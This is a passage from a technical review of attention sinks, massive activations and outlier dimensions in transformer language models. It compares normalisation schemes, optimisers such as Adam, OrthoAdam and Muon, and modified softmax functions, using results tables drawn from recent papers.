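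This score cannot reach zero because it includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1. With perfectly even attention, the first token would score about 0.29 in a sentence of 10 tokens and 0.18 in one of 20. The remaining 0.46 therefore probably reflects some real preference for the first token, but overstates its strength.

Massive activations thus account for a large part of the sink in this model, at least in the layer that follows. But the intervention may do more than remove them, because a strongly negative value in the trigger dimension also makes the feed-forward block add a different update to the first token. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, point out that many interventions on trained models change both the size and the direction of a vector, which makes the cause hard to isolate.

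A trained model's heads have also already learned queries that match one particular key, and those queries cannot adapt if the key changes afterwards. A model that never has massive activations during training could learn different queries or distinguish the first token in some other way. The experiment therefore shows how Llama 3.2 1B produces its sink, but only training models from scratch can show whether sinks require massive activations.

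### Training with smaller activations

Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a series of such models, changing one design choice at a time. Their baseline is a 7-billion-parameter, pre-norm Llama-style model. They give its training budget as 100 billion tokens, but the 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens they list amount to only 10 billion. They report one result for each configuration, so small differences between models mean little.

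Three of the models differ from the baseline in how they normalise:

- Sandwich normalisation keeps the RMSNorm before each block and adds another after it, which limits how much the block can add to the residual stream.
- Its QK variant also normalises each block's output, but normalises the input only for queries and keys.
- DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each entry separately into a bounded range.

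| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, QK variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

All three models kept their attention sinks and matched or slightly improved on the baseline's perplexity, though researchers disagree about how much DynamicTanh hurts performance in other settings.

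The result for sandwich normalisation is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. For the key to be constant, the extreme entries must dominate their vector, whatever their absolute size. If the other entries are around 1, an entry of 520 still makes up 98.5 per cent of the squared length, compared with 67 per cent for an entry of 92. With an entry of 520, RMSNorm therefore still produces a nearly constant vector.

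DynamicTanh gives a cleaner test because it squashes every entry separately. One large entry cannot shrink the others, so this model cannot use the path from spike to sink described above. It still has the highest sink ratio of the four. Sun and colleagues found that it also uses the first token as its sink, which they attribute to unspecified "alternative strategies". One possible basis is that the first token can attend only to itself, which already sets it apart from other tokens.

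Sun and colleagues take the QK variant as confirmation that models produce massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. But in this variant, values and feed-forward blocks receive their input without normalisation, so an entry of several thousand would reach them at full size and disrupt their output. That disruption alone may keep massive activations from developing during training.

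The largest activation and the sink ratio also did not change together when the feed-forward block was changed. The model with extra attention blocks in place of feed-forward blocks had a largest activation of only 637 but the highest sink ratio in the series, 73.9 per cent. The ratio was 69.3 per cent with GELU blocks and 58.9 per cent with single linear layers.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports similar evidence from much smaller models. It tested Block Attention Residuals, which replace the plain running sum over depth with a mechanism that limits the sum's size by design. The average largest activation fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention on the sink rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202.

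### Large activations with few sinks

Evidence in the other direction is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues (2026) varied the width of the attention heads, on the theory that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from ordinary keys. In one set of models, every layer had 32 heads, whatever their width. In another, layers with narrower heads had more of them, which kept the total at 4,096 dimensions per layer.

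| Dimensions per head | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Largest activation, 32 heads | Sink ratio, fixed total | Largest activation, fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 315 | 30.8% | 1,750 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 829 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 2,112 | 44.1% | 2,523 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 256 | – | – | 52.1% | 3,429 |

Wider heads clearly favour sinks, but the reason may be simpler than the theory suggests. An attention score is a dot product divided by the square root of the head's width. If every query and key entry has size 1, the largest possible score is about 2.8 in a head with 8 dimensions and 11.3 in a head with 128. For one token to receive 0.3 of the attention in a text of 64 tokens, its score must exceed the others by about 3.3. A narrow head therefore needs larger entries to produce a sink.

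With 32 heads, narrowing them reduces both the sink ratio and the largest activation, but it also weakens the model, raising perplexity from 10.1 to 11.3. The models with a fixed total number of dimensions across heads are more informative. With 512 heads of 8 dimensions, the largest activation is 1,205 and the sink ratio is 11.0 per cent. A model with a smaller total, split into 8 heads of 128 dimensions, has almost the same largest activation, 1,253, but a sink ratio of 37.1 per cent.

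However, the sink ratio counts heads regardless of their width. Eleven per cent of 512 heads is about 56 sink heads per layer, compared with about 15 in the baseline. So the narrow-head model has more sink heads, although they make up a smaller share of its attention capacity.

The widest separation between massive activations and attention sinks came from changing which predictions counted towards the training loss. The baseline model learned from its predictions at every position from 1 to 4,096. Sun and colleagues also trained models that learned only from predictions late in the text.

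| Positions included in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Leaving out the first 1,023 positions cut the sink ratio by more than two thirds and increased the largest activation tenfold. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly serve predictions from short contexts. In their models, sink heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, apart from the sink itself. They argue that these heads use the first token to reduce the influence of distant text, which is less necessary when the model trains only on long contexts.

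This conclusion depends on a measurement that does not suit these models. Sun and colleagues always calculated the sink ratio on 64 tokens. A model whose loss starts at position 1,024 was never trained to predict well at those positions, and it may have strong sinks further on. Even at position 3,000, a head often needs only nearby words, so it is unclear why it would stop using a sink. These models have large activations and few sinks in short texts, but the paper did not measure whether the same is true in the long texts the models were trained on.

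Owen and colleagues report a less extreme separation. They added a learned key and value to each head, as Gu and colleagues had done. In GPT-2, this reduced the massive activations and moved much of the attention to the added key. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the added key attracted attention in layers 3 to 6, but the massive activations did not shrink.

### Gradients that gather at the sink

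A constant key does not require activations in the thousands, so something else must explain why they grow so large. Chen and colleagues look for the reason in the backward pass, when training sends gradients from the loss back through the network. For one head, let $v_s$ be the value of token $s$, $y_t$ the head's weighted sum of values at token $t$, and $a_{ts}$ the weight that $t$ gives to $s$. The gradient that reaches the value is then

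$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, \nabla_{y_t} L$$

Attention weights carry values forward and gradients back. If 2,000 tokens each give the first token a weight of 0.9, its value receives 1,800 times the part that those tokens' gradients have in common, while the parts that differ from token to token partly cancel. The other tokens each receive a total weight of only about 0.1 on average. Chen and colleagues call this concentration of gradient on the first token a gradient sink.

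They measured it by dividing the size of the gradient at the first token by the average over the next 31 tokens, at the normalised input to each attention block. The median ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they had trained and in pretrained Llama, Qwen and GLM models. They computed the pretrained models' gradients on a test batch, and these may differ from the gradients during the original training. Most of the excess gradient came through the values, and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, because the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is the same whatever its query is.

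RMSNorm can dampen this gradient. If $n$ is the normalised version of a vector $x$, and $g_i$ are the learned weights, then

$$\|\nabla_x L\| \le \frac{\max_i |g_i|}{\text{RMS}(x)}\,\|\nabla_n L\|$$

In the Llama 2 7B example, the first token has a root-mean-square of about 48, so this limit is 160 times lower for it than for a token with a root-mean-square of 0.3 and the same incoming gradient. In their trained models, Chen and colleagues found that the attention block greatly amplifies the gradient at the first token, RMSNorm then shrinks it, and the total gradient in the residual stream usually changes little from block to block. They conclude that massive activations regulate the extra gradient that sinks create.

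McClendon and colleagues tested the relation between vector size and gradient by zeroing large dimensions of a sink token one at a time. The gradient multiplied by the root-mean-square stayed nearly constant, at 0.94 without the largest dimension and between 0.89 and 0.95 without other large ones. Zeroing the largest dimension changed the root-mean-square by only about 5 per cent because several other dimensions were also large.

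The damping therefore depends on the length of the whole vector. This could explain why a sink token has a long vector, but not why one or two dimensions hold most of its length, as in Llama 2 7B. McClendon and colleagues also note that the inequality gives a minimum size for keeping the gradient below a chosen level, with no penalty for a larger size. It cannot predict where growth will stop. It also doesn't explain why growth starts, since the loss depends on how good the predictions are, not on how small the gradients are.

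### The V-scale test

If massive activations are a response to gradient sinks, another way of damping the gradient should make them smaller. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

$$\hat v = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2 + C}\,v$$

Each head learns its own positive constant $C$. A value whose squared length is nine times $C$ keeps 90 per cent of its length, and its gradient passes back almost unchanged. A value whose squared length is a ninth of $C$ shrinks to a tenth of its length. The part of its gradient that lies along the value shrinks to 28 per cent, and the rest shrinks to a tenth. Sink tokens usually have short values, so the change affects them most. The change does not directly alter the queries, the keys or RMSNorm.

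In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale reduced the median gradient-sink ratio from about 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's vector became much shorter, mainly because the feed-forward blocks produced smaller values. A model with a billion parameters gave the same result.

V-scale also shrinks short values in the forward pass, and this alone could explain the effect. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model that used the original values in the forward pass and applied V-scale only to the gradients. It too had much smaller massive activations and substantial sinks. This control is the best evidence for their account, because an explanation based only on the forward pass doesn't explain why the massive activations shrank.

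The billion-parameter V-scale model performed about as well as its baseline on standard tests. On a test that hides several facts in a long text and asks for one of them, it scored 71.6 per cent at 2,048 tokens, compared with 65.0 for the baseline. Results on harder tests with a single hidden fact were mixed. When weights and activations were quantized to 8 bits, with one fixed range for each set of activations, the baseline's retrieval accuracy at 2,048 tokens fell to nearly zero, while the V-scale model kept much of its retrieval ability.

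The models trained only on late predictions may be a counterexample to the gradient account. With few sinks, the first token should receive little gradient and need little damping. Yet the largest activations in these four models range from 7,193 to 42,365, compared with 3,818 in the baseline. This would fit the account if the models have strong sinks beyond position 1,024, where their training gradients come from. Measuring attention at those positions would test both the gradient account and the claim that long-context training removes sinks.

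### Separate roles in limiting mixing

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extends the idea that attention sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. In its account, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, because the weight these tokens put on the sink reduces the weight they put on one another, while massive activations limit mixing between the sink and the ordinary tokens.

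Normalisation is a plausible way for massive activations to let a token receive heavy attention without passing on much about itself. A sink that takes 0.9 of a head's attention could otherwise pass its own content to every later token. In a spike token, RMSNorm reduces nearly all of that content to almost zero before the head computes a value from it.

On this account, a model that can keep the sink's content out in another way should be able to have sinks without massive activations. The paper supports this prediction with an intervention in which removing the sink token's value vector restored the attention sink while the massive activations were entirely suppressed. The small models of Gu and colleagues, in which a learned key with a value of zero took over the sink, also fit this account.

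The mixing account and the gradient account can both be true, since the same large vector hides the sink's content in the forward pass and dampens its gradient in the backward pass. But they imply different results for the V-scale control that altered only the gradients. That control gave the model no new way to keep the sink's content out, so under the mixing account massive activations should have stayed as large as before. They shrank, which suggests that much of their size in ordinary models is a response to gradients.

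## Whether unconstrained training produces this geometry

One explanation for outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks is that the loss depends only on predictions, so training doesn't constrain the size or direction of activations, and extreme values develop as a result. This requires that large activations do the model no harm, that training rather than the architecture determines the axes, that different training would produce a different geometry, and that attention sinks arise from the same lack of constraint. Experiments mostly support the second and third conditions. However, large activations do have drawbacks during training, and attention sinks have a different cause.

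### The price of a large activation

Once an entry dominates its vector, RMSNorm makes further growth almost invisible to the next block. If size is free in this sense, a model should gain nothing from having more of it. Sun and colleagues (2026) retrained their 7-billion-parameter baseline with different optimiser settings, one run per setting:

| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
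|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Learning rate a quarter of the baseline | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Learning rate twice the baseline | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
| Learning rate four times the baseline | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |
| Learning rate held constant after warm-up | 10.7 | 56.8% | 2,870 |

Without weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled and perplexity got slightly worse. *TWEO* (CVPR 2026) adds a term to the loss that penalises extreme activations, which reduced them from more than 10,000 to under 20. Models trained this way in 8-bit arithmetic performed about as well as an ordinary 16-bit baseline.

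Sun and colleagues conclude that the size of massive activations varies largely independently of perplexity. The run without weight decay supports this, but among the runs with different learning rates, the models with the lowest perplexity also have the largest activations. They also treat the sink ratio as a sign of healthy optimisation, yet the run with a constant learning rate has the highest ratio in the table and a worse perplexity than the baseline.

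The weights that write a large activation do have a price, because weight decay shrinks them at every step. McClendon and colleagues built a model of the resulting balance. Let $w$ be the weights that write into the dimension with the massive activation. AdamW, the version of Adam that most language models use, updates them by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda w)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the decay coefficient and $\tilde g$ is the gradient after Adam has rescaled it. The weights grow as long as

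$$\tilde G = -\frac{\langle w, \tilde g\rangle}{\|w\|^2} > \lambda$$

The left side is the rate, relative to their present size, at which the gradient pushes the weights further along their own direction. Growth stops when this push has fallen to $\lambda$. Suppose that the activation's size $m$ is proportional to $\|w\|$, and that the absolute push, $\|w\|\tilde G$, changes with size as $m^q$. The peak size is then

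$$m_{\text{peak}} \propto \lambda^{-1/(1-q)}$$

To measure the exponent, McClendon and colleagues used a model with 51 million parameters and decay coefficients $\lambda$ of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The peak size scaled roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the decay halves the peak. Stronger decay also made the peak occur earlier, and without decay the activation did not peak during the run.

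The exponent alone is weak evidence for the balance, since some value of $q$ would fit almost any exponent. An exponent of −1/2 requires $q = -1$, meaning a push inversely proportional to the activation. If $q = -1$, the weights should also grow as the square root of training time while decay is still negligible, and McClendon and colleagues found that they did.

They also tested decay by resuming training from a checkpoint near the peak, with and without decay, using the same data in the same order and a constant learning rate. The median activation fell by 11 per cent with decay and kept rising without it, which shows that decay limits the general scale of activations in that model. The massive activation itself was noisier and only levelled off.

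The balance explains the activation's rise and peak but not its later decline. At a decay coefficient of 0.1, the activation shrank while the length of the weight vector rose from 10.8 to 11.5. The activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, and McClendon and colleagues do not know why.

The size of a massive activation therefore has little effect on the model's predictions, but the optimiser penalises large activations. Their size reflects the weight decay and the length of training as much as what the model does with them.

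### Which part of training picks the axes

A vector can be long without being long in one coordinate. Elhage and colleagues measured the difference with kurtosis, which compares the fourth power of a vector's entries with the square of their variance:

$$\text{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

If features point in random directions, the entries of an activation vector look like draws from a normal distribution, and their kurtosis is about 3. If one entry holds nearly all of the vector's length, the kurtosis approaches the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 in a model with 200 million parameters. When they randomly rotated the same activations, the kurtosis dropped to almost exactly 3.

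They then looked for whatever singles out the axes. LayerNorm was an obvious suspect, because it learns a separate scale for each dimension. A model with one scale for all dimensions still had outliers, if anything slightly worse ones. Another suspect was rounding error in computer arithmetic. To test it, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks:

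- With one rotation shared by all blocks, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. Rotated back into the axes that the blocks use, the same vectors were as heavy-tailed as in the baseline.
- With a different rotation at every point where a block reads from the stream or writes to it, the outliers almost disappeared in both places.

Both models performed about as well as the baseline, so transformers of this size don't need outliers on the axes. The outliers seem to form when all blocks store their weights in the same coordinates. This left the Adam optimizer as the most likely cause.

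Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m_i$ of its gradient and $v_i$ of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing each weight's step separately makes the result depend on the axes. From a gradient of (1, 0), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 0). Turn the gradient by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71), and the step becomes proportional to (1, 1), which is 41 per cent longer. Plain gradient descent takes a step of the same length in both cases. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) draws the same line in a simpler setting, where a weight matrix is the product of two factors. Gradient descent and the optimisers Muon and Shampoo respect the rotational symmetry of the loss, while Adam and its relative RMSProp do not.

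In a LessWrong post, Caples and Neuhaus ran an experiment that Elhage and colleagues had not. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Adam produced an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) above 100. Gradient descent kept it near zero but needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Caples and Neuhaus call the result conclusive, and for a model of this size it is strong evidence that Adam matters. But it does not explain how large values end up on one axis, and they leave that mechanism open. In the example above, Adam took the longer step when the gradient was spread over both axes, which would seem to favour spreading values across axes.

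McClendon and colleagues found part of an answer for dimensions that are already large. In Pythia-410m, the raw gradient's push on the weights behind these dimensions is around 0.0001, far too weak to withstand a decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam's rescaling, the push exceeds the decay. Adam divides by the typical size of each gradient, so a small but persistent gradient can have a large effect. (The researchers estimated the rescaling from other text after training, not from the optimiser's own records.)

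### OrthoAdam

Gradient descent is too slow to replace Adam in practice. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, therefore tried to keep Adam's speed while removing its attachment to the axes. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, assigns a fixed random rotation $Q$ to each set of weights. At every step it rotates the gradient, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back:

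$$\bar g = Qg, \qquad \bar s = \frac{\bar m}{\sqrt{\bar v}+\epsilon}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, Q^\top \bar s$$

Here $\bar m$ and $\bar v$ are the running averages of $\bar g$ and its square. Adam's rescaling still favours certain directions, but they are no longer the axes of the residual stream.

The best-known results come from models that also use softmax-plus-one, which lets a head attend to nothing. The table separates the two changes where possible. All of these models normalise with a single learned scale instead of one for each dimension.

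| Model | Training | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 130M | Adam | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 style, 130M | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 style, 130M | OrthoAdam and softmax-plus-one | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama style, 130M | Adam | 17.4 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama style, 130M | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama style, 130M | OrthoAdam and softmax-plus-one | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
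| GPT-2 style, 1.4B | Adam | 13.4 | 1,656.5 | 351.9 |
| GPT-2 style, 1.4B | OrthoAdam and softmax-plus-one | 13.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

In the small GPT-2-style model, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens and left those at the first token almost intact. This fits the view that outlier dimensions and massive activations have partly separate causes. In the Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone changed nothing. This result does not fit Kaul and colleagues' own claim that adaptive optimisers such as Adam are the primary cause of outliers.

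In their shorter runs with 130-million-parameter models, low kurtosis also depended on using a single normalisation scale. With OrthoAdam and softmax-plus-one, kurtosis was 3.0 with a single scale, but a learned scale for each dimension raised it to 188 for LayerNorm and 381 for RMSNorm. The RMSNorm figure is higher than the 230 they measured for Adam with the same RMSNorm, so learned per-dimension scales can evidently align outliers with the axes even without Adam.

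Outliers remained both when Elhage and colleagues removed LayerNorm's separate scales but kept Adam, and when Kaul and colleagues removed Adam's preference for particular axes but kept the scales. Training has at least two ways to single out an axis, and removing one is not enough to prevent outliers. The LayerNorm experiment therefore doesn't rule out the scales as a cause.

Adam does not guarantee outliers either. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) redesigned the transformer block but kept AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the new block lowered kurtosis at least tenfold throughout training. At 7 billion, kurtosis never rose above 10, and the loss matched that of a pre-norm model.

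### A trillion tokens without the usual outliers

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) found that outlier dimensions depend on the optimisation conditions during pretraining, and proposed choosing a training recipe that suppresses them. Work on 8-bit models in 2022 had suggested that systematic outliers emerge once models pass roughly 6 billion parameters, but Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues disputed that size was the cause.

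Outliers also vary between models with the same architecture. *S2D* (2026) compared three such vision models and found that outliers grew from CLIP to SigLIP to SigLIP2, which it attributes to longer pretraining. But the three models also have different training objectives, and in Sun and colleagues' language models, doubling the training data halved the largest activation.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of a different recipe in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They used a three-part recipe to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and report that it stayed free of outliers throughout.

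The main one is Muon, an optimiser that treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix $G$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each. Muon approximately replaces $G$ with $UV^\top$, which gives all directions equal strength. If the gradient is rotated, the update rotates with it, so no axis is special. The recipe also gives each normalisation layer a single learned scale. Adam still trains the large embedding tables, because running Muon on them takes a lot of computation, and an additional learned matrix spreads any outliers from the embeddings over many dimensions.

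Park and colleagues compared recipes in shorter runs of 100 billion tokens:

| Training | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity with 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | About 100,000 |
| Muon for all layers, no other change | 361.35 | 11.7 | About 1,000,000 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.4 |

Changing only the optimiser left severe outliers, as it had with OrthoAdam. The full recipe removed them without raising perplexity and made training only about 2 per cent longer. This is the strongest evidence that outliers on the axes come from ordinary training rather than from the task of predicting text.

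A kurtosis near 3 means that no axis stands out, but a vector can still have most of its length in one direction that runs diagonally across the axes. The activations that Elhage and colleagues rotated had a kurtosis near 3 but kept all their structure. Cosine similarity does not change under rotation, so a diagonal direction shared by all tokens would distort comparisons just as a single outlier dimension does.

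In Kaul and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest entry at the first token, averaged over layers, fell from 56,798 to 182. Rotation alone cannot explain this drop, because spreading 56,798 evenly over 2,000 dimensions would still leave entries of about 1,270. The vectors must also have become shorter. Kurtosis alone cannot show whether the vectors shortened in Park and colleagues' model, which uses an extra embedding matrix to spread values across dimensions.

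### Attention sinks answer to a constraint

Attention weights have less freedom than activations, because softmax forces them to sum to one. The recipes that remove outliers do not remove attention sinks, which suggests that sinks do not come from the same freedom as outliers. Park and colleagues found that heads in their model still concentrate attention on specific tokens. With OrthoAdam alone, the first token in the small GPT-2-style model received the most attention for 42 per cent of pairs of a head and an attending token, compared with 53 per cent with Adam. Guo and colleagues had already seen sinks without outliers in toy models trained with plain gradient descent.

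In experiments by Gu and colleagues, dropping the requirement that attention weights sum to one nearly removed sinks. Training settings also affect how many heads form a sink. When Sun and colleagues varied only the optimiser settings and the amount of training data, the sink ratio ranged from 18.6 to 63.3 per cent.

The sink's position is less fixed. Kaul and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model with the ordinary softmax but let the first ten tokens all attend to one another. Every token could then see all ten, instead of only the first, and the sink formed at the fifth.

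### What differs between runs

McClendon and colleagues compared training runs that differ only in their random seed. These are the three dimensions with the largest values at the sink token:

| Model | Seed | Top three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 51M model | 1337 | 207, 399, 308 |
| 51M model | 2024 | 263, 114, 399 |
| Pythia-410m | Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Pythia-410m | 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Pythia-410m | 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

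The three Pythia runs have no large dimension in common, as would usually happen if the dimensions were chosen at random from 1,024. The two small runs share dimension 399. Two random sets of three dimensions out of 512 would overlap less than 2 per cent of the time, but one pair of runs is too little evidence to conclude that the architecture favours that dimension. The number of large dimensions, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink token also vary with the seed.

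Within a training run, the same dimensions stay largest. In Pythia-410m, the three that finish largest hold the top three ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000, and the same three rank highest in ten unrelated passages. Other large dimensions fade as training continues, and the top three's share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55 per cent at step 16,000 to 99 per cent at step 143,000. It is unknown why these three survive, since the optimiser's push on them overlaps with its push on the dimensions that fade.

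The index and exact size of a large dimension therefore vary by chance between training runs. A finding about dimension 357 in Pythia-410m should carry over to later checkpoints of that run, but not to the same model trained with another seed. Comparing two models coordinate by coordinate would match unrelated dimensions. Models trained with the usual recipe share only the general pattern, in which a few dimensions hold most of the length of one token's vector and many heads attend to that token. Researchers have to locate the dimensions again in every model, but running a few texts through a finished model should be enough to find them.

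McClendon and colleagues also warn that suppressing the large dimensions would make the sink re-form on others, and they cite the seed experiments as confirmation. Those experiments show that the large dimensions differ between training runs, which doesn't establish that suppression would move the sink within a run. When McClendon and colleagues suppressed a massive activation in their small model and resumed training, it grew back in the same dimension.

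Their warning about looking at one dimension at a time has better support. In Pythia-410m at step 16,000, removing any one of the top three dimensions lowered attention on the sink by only 0.004 to 0.015. Removing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects, so a researcher who tested them one at a time could easily conclude that none mattered.

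## Changing the softmax so that a head can attend to nothing

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when the head has nothing to add to a token. According to the no-op argument, this constraint causes attention sinks and the large activations that produce them. If so, a model whose heads can give every token a weight near zero should develop neither. Researchers have tested this by training models with a modified softmax, and the results differ for sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions.

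### Three formulas and one example

Clipped softmax, which Bondarenko and colleagues proposed, stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$a = \text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\text{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \zeta\ge 1,\quad \gamma\le 0$$

The constants $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ stay fixed during training. With $\zeta=1$ and $\gamma=-0.03$, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.485, and every weight below 0.03/1.03, or about 0.029, becomes exactly zero. (The paper prints this threshold as $\gamma/(\zeta-\gamma)$, which would be negative, so a minus sign must be missing.)

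Softmax-plus-one adds 1 to the denominator, and a learned sink term replaces that 1 with $e^s$, where each head learns its own number $s$:

$$\text{softmax-plus-one:}\quad a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{x_j}} \qquad\qquad \text{learned sink term:}\quad a_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{e^{s}+\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Softmax-plus-one and softmax with a learned sink term both work like an ordinary softmax with one extra token whose value vector is zero. That token's score is 0 in softmax-plus-one and $s$ with a learned sink term.

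Suppose that a head finds nothing relevant and gives every token a score of −2. The table shows the attention that the real tokens receive:

| Function | Weight of each of 3 tokens | Total for 3 tokens | Total for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipped softmax, γ = −0.03 | 0.313 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Softmax-plus-one | 0.096 | 0.289 | 0.931 |
| Learned sink term, s = 3 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.403 |

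With clipped softmax, a head can attend to nothing by giving every token the same score, if there are at least 35 tokens. With fewer, each token's equal share is above the threshold and isn't clipped to zero. With softmax-plus-one, the total attention weight depends on how high the scores are. If all three scores fall from −2 to −5, the total drops from 0.289 to 0.020, while the weights from an ordinary softmax would stay the same. Raising $s$ from 0 to 3 has the same effect as lowering all the scores by 3.

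For a head to attend to nothing under softmax-plus-one, the real tokens' scores must still lie as far below the extra token's score as they would below a real sink's. But the extra token's score is a constant, so no real token needs extreme entries in its residual stream to stand out from the rest. A learned $s$ can also supply part of this gap between scores.

### Clipped softmax in BERT and in an image model

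Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch on 128-token sequences from books and Wikipedia, with two runs per setting. They measured outliers in the output of the attention layers, so their results do not separate massive activations from outlier dimensions. The last column gives perplexity with weights and activations stored as 8-bit numbers (W8A8).

| γ | Perplexity | Largest value | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
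|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary softmax) | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| −0.005 | 4.44 | 407 | 1,963 | 75.3 |
| −0.01 | 4.35 | 198 | 1,581 | 7.06 |
| −0.025 | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| −0.04 | 4.51 | 19.8 | 85 | 4.65 |

With the clipping parameter set to −0.025, clipping removed almost all of the outliers and slightly improved perplexity. The clipped model stored in 8 bits was nearly as good as the original, whereas 8-bit storage ruined the ordinary model.

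A control supports the no-op explanation. When the group set $\gamma$ to 0 and $\zeta$ to 1.03, the function could output exact ones but not exact zeros. The largest value stayed at 741 and W8A8 perplexity at 1,469. So the benefit comes from clipping low weights to zero, which lets a head ignore tokens. This is better evidence than the group's earlier observation that outliers and no-ops occur together in a trained BERT.

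The result for images is equally good, but an extra LayerNorm just after the image patches enter the network accounts for nearly all of the improvement. A vision transformer with 22 million parameters fell from 80.75 to 69.24 per cent accuracy when converted to 8 bits, while a version with both clipping and the extra LayerNorm fell only from 80.89 to 79.77. With the LayerNorm and an ordinary softmax, accuracy fell from 80.98 to 79.62. Clipping without the LayerNorm also helped, with accuracy falling from 80.24 to 78.71, but it lowered accuracy before conversion by about half a point.

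### Why the length of the text matters

The average attention weight over $T$ tokens is $1/T$, so a fixed threshold cuts off more of the weights in a long text than in a short one. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore suggest setting $\gamma = -\alpha/T$. They trained a six-layer BERT with maximum lengths from 32 to 256 tokens, and values of $\alpha$ between 2 and 4 reduced the outliers and kept perplexity good at every length.

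This adjusts $\gamma$ to the training length but not to the length of each text the model later processes. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, fine-tuned BERT-base models on GLUE, a set of language tasks with texts of varying length. The model with an ordinary softmax averaged 81.7, while the one with a clipped softmax averaged 68.1. Pretraining perplexity did not predict this drop, since the clipped model's was lower.

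Their explanation starts from the sum of the weights. If no weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the clipped weights add up to

$$\zeta + (T-1)\gamma$$

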